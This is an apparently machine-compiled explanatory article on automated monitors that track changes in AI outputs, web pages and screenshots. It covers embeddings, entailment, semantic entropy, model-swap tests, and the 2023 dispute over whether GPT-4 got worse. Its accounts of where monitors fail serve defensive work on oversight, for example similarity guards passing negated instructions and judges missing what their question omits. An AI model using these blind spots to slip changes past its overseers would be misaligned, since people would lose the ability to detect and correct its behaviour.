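# Telling semantic change from cosmetic change in automated oversight monitors

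## What a monitor compares, and which changes matter

An automated monitor is a program that scores the outputs of another system, or a scene such as a web page or a camera view, and alerts a person when the scores cross a limit. Companies use monitors on chatbots, software agents, documents, code, and cameras because no staff could read or watch everything. Most changes in these streams are harmless, such as a chatbot's new greeting or a cloud darkening a car park. If the monitor alerts its reviewers to every such change, they have no time left for the change that matters. Process plants and hospitals had this problem long before AI did. At Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, alarms swamped the operators before the explosion of 1994.

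In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and concluded that common terms and tested methods are still at an early stage. They list detecting drift, meaning gradual change in a system's behaviour, among the open challenges. One of their six kinds of monitoring checks whether a system continues to work as intended. Two people can intend different things by the same system, so they may disagree about whether it does.

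### The parts of a monitor

Suppose an online shop's AI agent answers 1,000 refund requests a day. About 2% of its replies promise a refund that the shop's policy does not allow, and the shop accepts this. Then the model's supplier releases a new version. It might change only the greetings, or it might also raise the share of out-of-policy promises to 6%, which is 60 a day instead of 20.

A monitor for this agent starts from an *observation*, which is one reply and the request it answers. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes an observation as a triple, Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ), where Pₜ is the prompt and its context, Rₜ is the model's response and Uₜ is any feedback that follows from a user or a tool. The monitor then reduces the observation to a *score*, a single number for the property the shop cares about, such as how likely the reply is to promise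 too much. It compares new observations with a *baseline*, the record of accepted behaviour, which here is a few weeks of replies from the old version. A *threshold* sets how far a score may go before the monitor raises an *alarm*, and a *reviewer* reads the alarms and decides what to do. Xie lists recalibration, an audit and the suspension of a feature among the possible responses.

Alarms come in two kinds. An *item alarm* concerns a single output, session or scene. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raises alarms of this kind. IT Brief UK reported that it reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, looks for behaviour at odds with the user's intent or company rules, assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. A *stream alarm* signals that the distribution of scores over many observations has shifted. Xie describes the move from item alarms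 to stream alarms as a change of question, from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" In Xie's notation, the scores follow a distribution F₀ up to an unknown moment and F₁ after it, and the monitor raises the alarm at the first time t when a statistic W, computed from all the scores so far, exceeds a limit b.

The shop needs both, because an item alarm can stop one bad promise before the money leaves but cannot show that the new version is worse than the old. The old version made bad promises too. About 20 of the 60 a day would have happened anyway, and you can't tell from the text of a reply whether it is one of the extra 40. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, describes a similar case in which a travel assistant is told to list non-stop flights first and occasionally fails to after an unannounced model update. No error appears in any log,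 and weeks pass before anyone sees the pattern. Tools that watch only errors and response times cannot catch this.

Some harms exist only in the aggregate. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a user who has an AI click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a classifier that sees one click at a time has little evidence to tell which. Their monitor uses a language model to summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time, so that a reviewer can see the pattern of use and trace it back to the interactions behind it. Human raters judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was present. The researchers found the second-level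 summaries harder to assess because they contain more inference.

### Semantic and cosmetic change

A *semantic change* alters what an output says or does, or what a scene contains, in a way that matters for a stated purpose. A *cosmetic change* alters wording, format or appearance in a way that makes no difference for that purpose. The same change can therefore be cosmetic for one purpose and semantic for another. For the shop, a new greeting on all 1,000 replies is cosmetic and 40 extra promises are semantic, although a program that compares raw text would score the greeting as by far the larger change. If the shop's marketing department had paid for the old greeting, it would need a monitor that scores changes differently.

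At one extreme, every systematic change matters. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the internet addresses where customers query a large language model (LLM). Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two others did not reply. The method costs about 14 cents per endpoint a year at the prices they used and can detect a single step of further training, but it does not show what changed or whether the change is important. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a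 superficial alteration to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The researchers accept these limits because any systematic change can spoil the reproducibility of research. For the shop, the same alarm would only be a reason to look more closely.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the null hypothesis as θ₀ = θ₁, meaning that the model's parameters are the same now as at the start. A false positive is then an alarm raised when the parameters have not changed. The shop's null hypothesis is that the share of out-of-policy promises has not risen. If an update changed every parameter of the model but did not affect its promises about refunds, an alarm would be a correct detection under the paper's hypothesis and a false positive under the shop's. A change detector's error rate therefore means little unless we know which kind of change it counts.

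A small technical change can also have large effects for some users. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening case in which a subtle software update to the mammography equipment altered the brightness values in the images. The AI model that read the images had not changed, but the rate at which it recalled women for further examination tripled. The remedy was to reset the decision threshold for the new software version. The review, which sets out the view of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator, proposes judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact.

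### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In the summer of 2023, researchers disagreed publicly over which changes count. On 18 July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. On 500 questions about whether a given number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The paper also tested the models on 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that tests submitted programs automatically. The share of GPT-4's answers that LeetCode accepted exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The next day, the prime-number result made a headline in Confino (2023), *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, which reported a fall from 98% to 2%.

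The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper they were answering contained no evidence of lost capability. A model acquires its capabilities in an expensive first round of training, and developers then adjust its behaviour often and cheaply, so one should expect its behaviour to change while its capabilities stay the same. They traced the fall in working code to extra text around the programs. The June version put a line of formatting marks before and after its code, which make a chat window display the program in its own box. LeetCode's judge received the marks along with the program and rejected the whole submission.

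On one detail they misread the paper. They wrote that Chen and colleagues had checked only whether the code would run and not whether it was correct, but the July text already defines success as acceptance by LeetCode's judge, which requires passing its tests. About the cause they were largely right, and the proof came from the other side. In a revised version of the paper Chen and colleagues stripped out everything that was not code and submitted the answers again:

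| GPT-4 answers accepted, of 50 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 26 (52%) | 5 (10%) |
| After removal of non-code text | 26 (52%) | 35 (70%) |

The programs had improved, but they were delivered in a less usable form. The marks are cosmetic, and even helpful, for a person reading the answer in a chat window, but they are semantic for a program that runs the text unedited, because they stop the code from running. The prompt had also asked for only the code, so the June version was disobeying an instruction. The revised paper also has a case where the June version did better. A question-answering agent built on the LangChain software framework needed GPT-4's replies in a fixed format, and in March GPT-4 could find a correct answer and still fail because the software could not parse it. The agent's rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June.

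All 500 numbers in the July test of identifying primes were prime, so a model that said "yes" every time would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that no shortcut would work. GPT-4 almost always called a number prime in its March version and composite in its June version. They think neither version was doing the arithmetic in most cases. The apparent collapse in ability was mostly a change in the default guess, and a test using only composites would have shown a large improvement.

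That does not explain the whole finding. Chen and colleagues added composites to the revised test, along with a second task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1). GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Instructing it to think step by step added 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June, when it mostly gave an answer without showing any reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor had reproduced the same loss of visible reasoning on the primes. In slides from October 2023, they argued that GPT-4's capability had not degraded, that its behaviour had changed for certain prompts, and that slightly different prompts would bring the capability back. They also granted that such a change can break a product built on the model. The two sides therefore ended closer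 on the facts than the headlines suggested, but they still disagreed about whether "worse" should refer to what a model can do or to what it does with people's existing prompts.

For someone building a monitor, the second sense is usually the one that matters, because customers depend on existing prompts. The monitor should therefore score an output in the form its user receives. Scoring the code again after a clean-up takes little work and would have shown a reviewer immediately that the format had changed but the programming had not.

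The revised paper includes two more measurements worth copying. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. A baseline that stores only an average would miss most of that change. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions. When each version was asked the same questions twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, and the 27% is hard to judge without those rates.

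### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the shop installs an item monitor and has people check by hand all 1,000 replies from one ordinary day under the old version. The counts might look like this.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund outside policy | 18 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Keeps to policy | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

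The *catch rate* is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases the monitor checks that are real, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Reviewers notice precision most directly, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. If the new version raises the base rate to 6% and the monitor does not change, there will be 54 real alarms and 47 false ones that day, and precision will rise to just over half.

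The shop can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would also miss more bad promises because the scores of good and bad replies overlap. Some bad promises are worded cautiously and score low, while some proper refunds sound generous and score high. A stricter threshold might lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% and the catch rate from 90% to 60%. The reviewer would then read about 22 alarms a day instead of 67, and more than half of the 22 would be real, but the monitor would miss 8 bad promises instead of 2. To improve both rates at once, the shop needs a score that separates good replies from bad ones more cleanly.

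For stream alarms, the main drawback of reducing false alarms is slower detection. Suppose the shop could label every reply correctly and counted out-of-policy promises in blocks of 100 replies, expecting 2 per block under the old version and 6 under the new. An alarm at 5 or more would sound falsely about once every two days and would detect a real shift to 6% after about 140 replies on average. Raising the threshold to 8 would cut false alarms to roughly one every three and a half months, but the average wait after a real shift would grow to about 400 replies, by which time the agent would have made about 24 out-of-policy promises. Rules that carry evidence over from one block to the next, such as cumulative sums, detect shifts sooner for the same rate of false alarms, but reducing that rate still increases the delay.

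Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold for reporting a change because they had no way of knowing when a provider had really changed a model. Their statistic had to pass a fixed minimum and also stand at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Each of the 37 changes they reported is therefore hard to attribute to noise, but the number of smaller changes they left out is unknown.

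## Comparing AI outputs by meaning instead of wording

To compare outputs by meaning, a monitor needs a score that stays low when an AI system rewords an answer and rises when the answer makes a different commitment. This is difficult because a semantic change can alter fewer words than a cosmetic one. For example, if the baseline answer from the shop's refund agent is "Refunds are available within 30 days", then "You can get your money back within thirty days" is a cosmetic variant, and "Refunds are not available within 30 days" is a semantic variant that adds only one word.

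The semantic variant is one word away from the baseline, while the cosmetic variant shares only "within" and "days" with it. Real edits often look like this. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited the similarity checks that developers build into AI agents. Frias points out that people usually reverse an instruction by inserting or swapping a word, but restate it by replacing most of the words. The Jaccard index measures overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together. In Frias's test sentences, reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original and faithful rewrites had about 0.06, so a score based on wording would rate the reversals as closer to the original.

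### Text comparison after normalising the format

The crudest method removes formatting differences and then compares the remaining words. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) describes a typical clean-up that converts all characters to one encoding, replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones, deletes control characters and collapses repeated spaces. Adeola needed it because some source texts came from PDFs with stray line breaks that the rewritten versions often lacked, so a model could have learned to look for line breaks instead of facts. A monitor for customer replies might also convert text to lower case, write all numbers as digits and strip formatting marks like those behind the 2023 ChatGPT dispute.

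Each of these rules ignores some difference on the assumption that it never matters. Adeola also deleted every character outside the basic English set. This did no harm there, but for a shop it would turn both "€30" and "£30" into "30".

With "thirty" rewritten as "30", the cosmetic variant has an overlap of 3/12 (0.25) with the baseline, and the semantic variant has an overlap of 6/7 (0.86). The sentence "Refunds are now available within 30 days" also scores 0.86, so no threshold on this score can distinguish adding "now" from adding "not".

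The method takes almost no compute and is still worth running first. If a normalised reply is identical to one that the shop has already accepted for the same request, the monitor can skip the methods that need more compute. The request has to match as well, because "Yes, you can have a refund" is correct on day 12 but wrong on day 45.

### Distance between embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the aim as placing texts with similar meaning close together in a space of many dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

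cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a monitor can use 1 − cos as a distance. The network processes each text once, and the monitor can store the baseline's embeddings, so the comparison takes little enough compute to run on every reply.

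A network's training determines which texts it treats as similar, and for most networks topic matters more than truth. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline, and the ninth placed both at the same distance. Adeola ran a larger test with one small model on 8,327 texts. Each text had a faithful rewrite and a near-copy with one altered fact, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium", and the model placed the altered copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants moved it further from the original than adding a negation did.

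| Cosine with the original text | Same meaning, other words | Changed meaning, almost the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Cao, one headline, model gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Adeola, mean of 8,327 texts | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, one sentence | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The refund sentences have the same structure as Cao's headlines, so they should fall in the same order. A limit strict enough to catch the "not" would also flag the harmless rewording.

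These figures depend partly on the test pairs. Adeola's rewrites were on average five times as long as the originals, which makes the task unusually hard, although the model also failed on average in the quarter with the least expansion. When Cao used pairs that human raters had judged nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. That share fell to just under half for pairs that raters called roughly equivalent, so the method works less well the more an AI system rewords its answers.

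*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) made small controlled changes to English sentences and tested whether embedding models still matched a translation to the original rather than to the altered version. Across more than 275 languages, the models detected negation most reliably. They did worse with antonyms and with swapped roles, as in "the customer owes the shop" for "the shop owes the customer". Accuracy was also about 15% lower on paragraphs with one changed sentence than on single sentences. One test in *SAGE* (2025) checks whether a score places a text with superficial edits closer to the original than a text with shuffled words or sentences. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored no higher than 0.31 on this test, and text-embedding-3-small no higher than 0.03. Shuffling sentences may not change the meaning, though, since a shop can list two independent refund rules in either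 order.

Frias tested a guard in a working system that compared each rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. The guard caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning, because the lowest similarity among them was 0.83. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96. The guard did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should". Even the best threshold chosen in hindsight gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that pass) of at most 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50.

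Embeddings do contain some information about negation. Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap, and the two best models separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) In practice, overlap is not equal, and its effect on the score hides the weaker effect of negation. Frias tried to correct for this with a rule that used both cosine and overlap. After being fitted on the matched pairs, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of edited instructions and 0.53 on another set from a separate writing session. The samples are small, with ten pairs per cell and only one deployed system, but a developer who tested the rule only on the first set would have missed that it performed close to chance on the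 second.

Two other repairs change the embedding itself. Cao measured how much each dimension k helps, on average, to place paraphrases nearer than negations. Each dimension then received a weight proportional to exp(a·v̄ₖ), where v̄ₖ is that average and a sets the strength of the correction. This improved the handling of negation without retraining the network. Adeola retrained a network on rewrites and altered copies, which raised the share of correct rankings from 0.42% to 29.37%. The new network still ranked the altered copy above the rewrite most of the time, and it also penalised faithful summaries for leaving things out. For now, embeddings are better suited to matching a new sentence to its baseline counterpart than to deciding whether the two agree.

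### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two statements are equivalent if each entails the other. The baseline and the cosmetic variant entail each other, but the semantic variant contradicts the baseline.

Entailment also has a direction, unlike distance. If a new reply reads "Refunds are available within 30 days, and we pay the return postage", it entails the baseline, but the baseline does not entail it, so the agent has added a promise. A shop that is worried only about excessive promises can check whether its written policy entails each reply, and not the reverse.

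The test is old in linguistics. For AI outputs, the usual source is Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that a model makes up arbitrarily, so that the same question brings different answers on different tries. Their procedure has three steps:

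1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
2. Sort the answers into clusters. The program compares each answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster, and otherwise it starts a new one. The program reads the question along with the answers, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement that could entail anything.
3. Compute the entropy of the clusters, H = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀, where p꜀ is the share of answers in cluster c. (A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, with similar results.)

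Suppose the shop's agent answers a question about refunds ten times. Seven answers give 30 days in various wordings, one gives 14 days, one offers only store credit and one refuses refunds. The entropy over these four meanings is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.94. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant 30 days. A program that counted ten different wordings as ten different answers would get ln 10, or 2.30, whatever they meant. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues used entropy over meanings to predict wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

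For a change monitor, clustering answers by meaning is more useful than computing their entropy. If the old version of the agent always answers "30 days" and the new one always answers "14 days", the entropy is 0 for both. The monitor should keep the clusters and compare the share of each version's answers in each cluster.

Later work has found several weak points, most of them in the comparison of two answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested natural language inference (NLI) models, the small specialised networks that usually make this comparison. When one correct answer was terse and the other wordy, as with "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", the mean similarity was only 0.29. A terse "Yes, 30 days" from the refund agent could raise a false alarm for the same reason. An embedding model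 they tested made the opposite error, giving a similarity of 0.91 to answers that differed in a key fact. According to *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), splitting paraphrases raises the entropy and makes the model that wrote the answers look too uncertain, while merging distinct meanings lowers the entropy and makes that model look too sure.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement network on a model's own answers to factual questions. Training pulled pairs of correct answers together and pushed incorrect answers to the same question away, and the network read the question with each answer. Using it in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 settings. Their best variant reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. These gains may not carry over to refund policies with several conditions, since the training questions had short factual answers.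 On edited instructions, which are closer to the shop's case, Frias found that an NLI model's AUROC fell from 0.83 on familiar sentences to 0.53 on new ones. With only 40 new sentences, the true figure for new sentences could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71, but good results on trivia questions are not enough reason to install an NLI model without checking it first.

Clustering can also go wrong when context determines whether a difference matters. The clustering by Farquhar and colleagues separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as launch dates for a television service, and so counted an unimportant difference as uncertainty. Chains of approximate matches cause a related problem. "Within 30 days" roughly matches "within a month", which roughly matches "within 31 days". The clustering in *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that handle images and text, links every matching pair and treats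 each connected group as one meaning, so it would group all three although the first and last differ by a day.

The computation also grows quickly with the number of answers. Checking ten answers against each other in both directions takes 90 runs of the NLI model, and checking a hundred takes 9,900. The network of Hoche and colleagues processes each answer once. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reduces the work differently, by using embeddings to shortlist the most similar claims and checking entailment only within the shortlist. This is a sensible approach for a monitor, because the sentence with "not" would be shortlisted for its similar wording and the entailment check could then reject it.

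*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports an uncertainty score that needs only a single answer and performs about as well as methods that use many samples. This makes detecting confabulations cheaper, but the score produces no clusters for a change monitor to compare. No version of semantic entropy catches a model that is wrong in the same way every time, as Farquhar and colleagues state. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions.

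### Checks of effect

For code and agents, a monitor can often compare effects instead of text. It can run two programs on the same tests or compare *tool calls*, the structured commands that an agent sends to other software.

Suppose the three refund sentences are versions of the policy in the agent's instructions. In a sandbox, a closed copy of the shop's system with no real money, the monitor sends the agent the same request under each version, from a customer who wants to return a kettle after 12 days. The agent should issue a refund command with the right order number and amount under the baseline and the cosmetic variant, but no refund command under the semantic variant. The monitor can then compare the outputs by matching a few fields.

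Whether the test reveals a difference depends heavily on the request. If the kettle is 45 days old, the agent should refuse under all three sentences, so the test can't distinguish them. The shop therefore needs requests on both sides of every limit in its policy, such as day 29 and day 31, and must add more whenever the policy gains a condition. It also needs to compare permissions separately, because an update that lets the agent pay refunds above £100 is a semantic change even if no test request leads the agent to pay one.

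An effect check ignores wording completely. This works well for code but less well for replies to customers, because a reply can promise a refund without sending any command, and the shop may have to honour it. Pass-or-fail results are also coarse, so the monitor should store each one and not just the total, as with the medical exam in the ChatGPT study. Most of the effort goes into the sandbox and maintaining the test cases.

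### A model judge with a written question

The most flexible method is to give a language model both texts and a written question about them. Farquhar and colleagues did this to test for entailment. They prompted GPT-3.5 to answer "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and chose it over a specialised NLI model because its answers agreed well with those of human raters.

The judge can also answer questions other than whether one reply entails the other. The shop could ask: "Is there any customer who would get a refund under one of these replies but not under the other? Answer yes or no, and quote the words responsible." A competent judge would answer no for the cosmetic variant and yes for the semantic one, quoting "not", which also shows the reviewer where to start. The judge would ignore a new greeting when answering this question, but the marketing department could ask the same model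 to look only for greetings.

Small changes in how the judge's question is worded affect which differences count as semantic. *VISTA* prompts its judge to ignore differences in wording or level of detail and compare the core claims. With that instruction, Farquhar and colleagues would have avoided wrongly treating a year and a date as different in meaning. But in the shop example, the judge might let through "Refunds are available within 30 days on unopened items", because "on unopened items" looks like detail.

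A judge misses whatever its question leaves out, and style can sway its verdicts, so the shop has to test it on edits with known effects. Frias likewise recommends giving judges authority only over the kinds of edit they demonstrably catch. Each comparison requires a call to a language model, which is slow and expensive compared with an embedding, so the judge should receive only the replies that cheaper checks could not clear. The judge also usually runs on a supplier's servers, and if the supplier changes it, the monitor's scores can shift even when the agent stays the same.

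### Repeated answers and the size of the baseline

All these methods compare two texts, but an AI system does not have one answer to each prompt. Chauvin and colleagues distinguish two sources of variation. The first is deliberate. A language model computes a number zᵢ for every possible next token and then draws one at random with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the *temperature* T controls how far the model strays from its top choice. The second is accidental. Suppliers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different machines, which slightly alters the numbers zᵢ from one request to the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes the first source but not the second.

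A single old answer is a poor baseline. If the old version of the agent says "14 days" in one answer out of ten, one "14 days" answer from the new version is no evidence of a change. The baseline has to be a set of the old version's answers to the same prompt, large enough to show its usual mistakes.

Ten answers are often too few. A meaning that occurs 10% of the time is absent from ten samples with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and from thirty samples with probability 4%. The shop's out-of-policy promises occur 2% of the time, so it takes 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that semantic entropy estimated from the usual ten samples is too low on average. They borrowed a remedy from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n answers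 fall into k clusters, and f₁ of the clusters contain a single answer, one estimate of the true number of meanings is kn/(n − f₁). In the example with seven answers of "30 days" and three stray ones, that is 4 × 10/(10 − 3), or 5.7, so the agent probably has one or two answers that the shop has not seen. Many single-answer clusters suggest that the baseline needs more samples.

With a set of old answers and a set of new ones, the monitor can check whether the sets differ by more than each differs within itself. A standard measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), here in its squared form:

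MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

The function k scores the similarity of two answers, and its definition determines which changes the monitor can detect. Let k be 1 if two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If the share of answers that wrongly refuse a refund rises from 10% to 40%, and all the others give 30 days, the result is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If only the wording changes, the result is 0. With a k that compares characters, rewording alone would give a positive result.

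### Tests for any change in a model behind an API

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the MMD to test whether companies that sell access to a model serve the one they advertise. Their k counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. To check whether a difference is too large to be chance, one can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median catch rate of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models failed the test, and each audit cost less than $1.

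Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly use would cost more, about $146 a year for each model. Their log-probability tracking is far cheaper, but it works only if suppliers reveal the model's token probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a test that needs only the output. As T approaches zero in the formula above, all the probability moves to the top token, and a slight change in the model doesn't change the answer. But if two tokens tie for first place, each appears half the time, and the slightest change to the model can break the tie. The researchers found such prompts by sending very short inputs three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. They then sent five prompts three times a day to 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight of them. One supplier confirmed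 in its public changelog that it had redirected customers from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

These tests are well suited to finding unannounced model swaps because the tester doesn't have to guess what will change. Gao and colleagues retrained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles. Training tends to alter a model's behaviour everywhere, so almost any prompt will reveal it. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass covers only the prompts tested and does not certify that a reseller is honest.

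The size of the difference is also a weak guide to whether a change matters. Gao and colleagues found that their distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a set of programming problems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of services produced very different output but were equally bad at programming, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote gibberish. When such a test raises an alarm, the shop can rerun its refund questions through the entailment check or the judge.

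However, the shop cannot wait for that trigger. An employee might accidentally add "not" while editing the policy document that the agent consults. The agent would then start telling customers that they cannot get refunds, even though the supplier's model has not changed and every test for a changed model passes.

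## Comparing web pages, documents, code and camera scenes

The employee's stray "not" was in a policy document, so the shop could have caught it by monitoring the document as well as the agent's replies. People also use AI systems to watch web pages, terms of service, code and camera feeds. In each case the monitor converts what it observes into a representation that leaves out the usual cosmetic changes, and compares representations. The monitor cannot detect a change in anything the representation leaves out.

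### Web pages

Suppose the shop wants to know when a supplier raises the price of a kettle or lengthens the delivery time. The supplier's page may differ every time it loads because of advertisements, timestamps and rotating headlines. Many sites publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages and can show when each one last changed, but this information is unreliable. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) reports that fewer than 20% of sitemap change signals corresponded to a real change, and that fewer than half of real changes came with a signal. There is also no agreed definition of a change to a page, since a corrected typo or a new header matters for some uses but not others.

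The monitor can compare a page in three forms. One is the raw source, which is the code that the server sends. It includes session numbers and advertising scripts that differ on each visit, so two copies of the raw source almost always differ.

The second form is the extracted main text, which is the text a person would read. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compares checksums of this text. A checksum is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one character is edited. Comparing checksums takes almost no computing, but one timestamp in the text is enough to register as a change. To avoid this, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), which looks for websites that serve different content to AI agents, cuts the main text into overlapping runs of five words. It then computes a distance δ, which is 1 minus the share of runs that two copies have in common.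 It also fetches the page repeatedly to measure its natural variation v, and uses δ − v as the score.

That works for large differences, but on a page of 3,000 words a new price alters only five runs and adds about 0.003 to the distance. If rotating headlines move the distance by 0.02 from one visit to the next, the shop can't distinguish the new price from that normal variation. It would do better to extract the price and compare it separately. Extracted text also omits anything that isn't text, such as a price inside a picture or a box that the supplier has ticked in advance.

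The third form is the rendered image, a screenshot of what a visitor sees. Software teams compare screenshots before each release to catch accidental damage to a page. Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) built a test set for this task in *Beyond Pixel Diffs*. They sorted 37 kinds of change into meaningful ones, such as a missing button or a new price, and cosmetic ones, such as a shift of a few pixels, a slightly different font or a new date. A language model made one change to each page, and people checked the results. The methods performed as follows on the 1,961 test pairs.

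| Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Pixel comparison with a tolerance | 97.9% | 93.3% |
| Four models trained on such pairs | 93.6–96.2% | 2.6–14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, untrained for the task | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained for the task | 65.7% | 0.4% |

Pixel comparison catches every meaningful change only because it flags every pair. The trained models are far better, but about 87% of the pairs in the data set contained a meaningful change, while most of the changes a working monitor checks are cosmetic. The trained model with the highest catch rate caught 96.2% of meaningful changes and had a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 altered pages had meaningful changes, it would raise about 19 real alarms and 37 false ones. Real pages would probably be harder, because the test pages were synthetic and had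 one change each. The two untrained models are small and date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what current general models can do.

The list of cosmetic changes also needs checking against the monitor's purpose. Zhang and colleagues count dates as cosmetic, so a model trained on their pairs would learn to ignore a new delivery date. Some cosmetic changes are harder to list in advance. *XBIDetective* (2025), a tool that compares screenshots from different browsers, raised persistent false alarms about background pictures and placeholder text that changed on each visit. It never wrongly flagged an advertisement, probably because advertisements carry labels. Reloading the page several times would show which parts vary, but this takes time and computing power.

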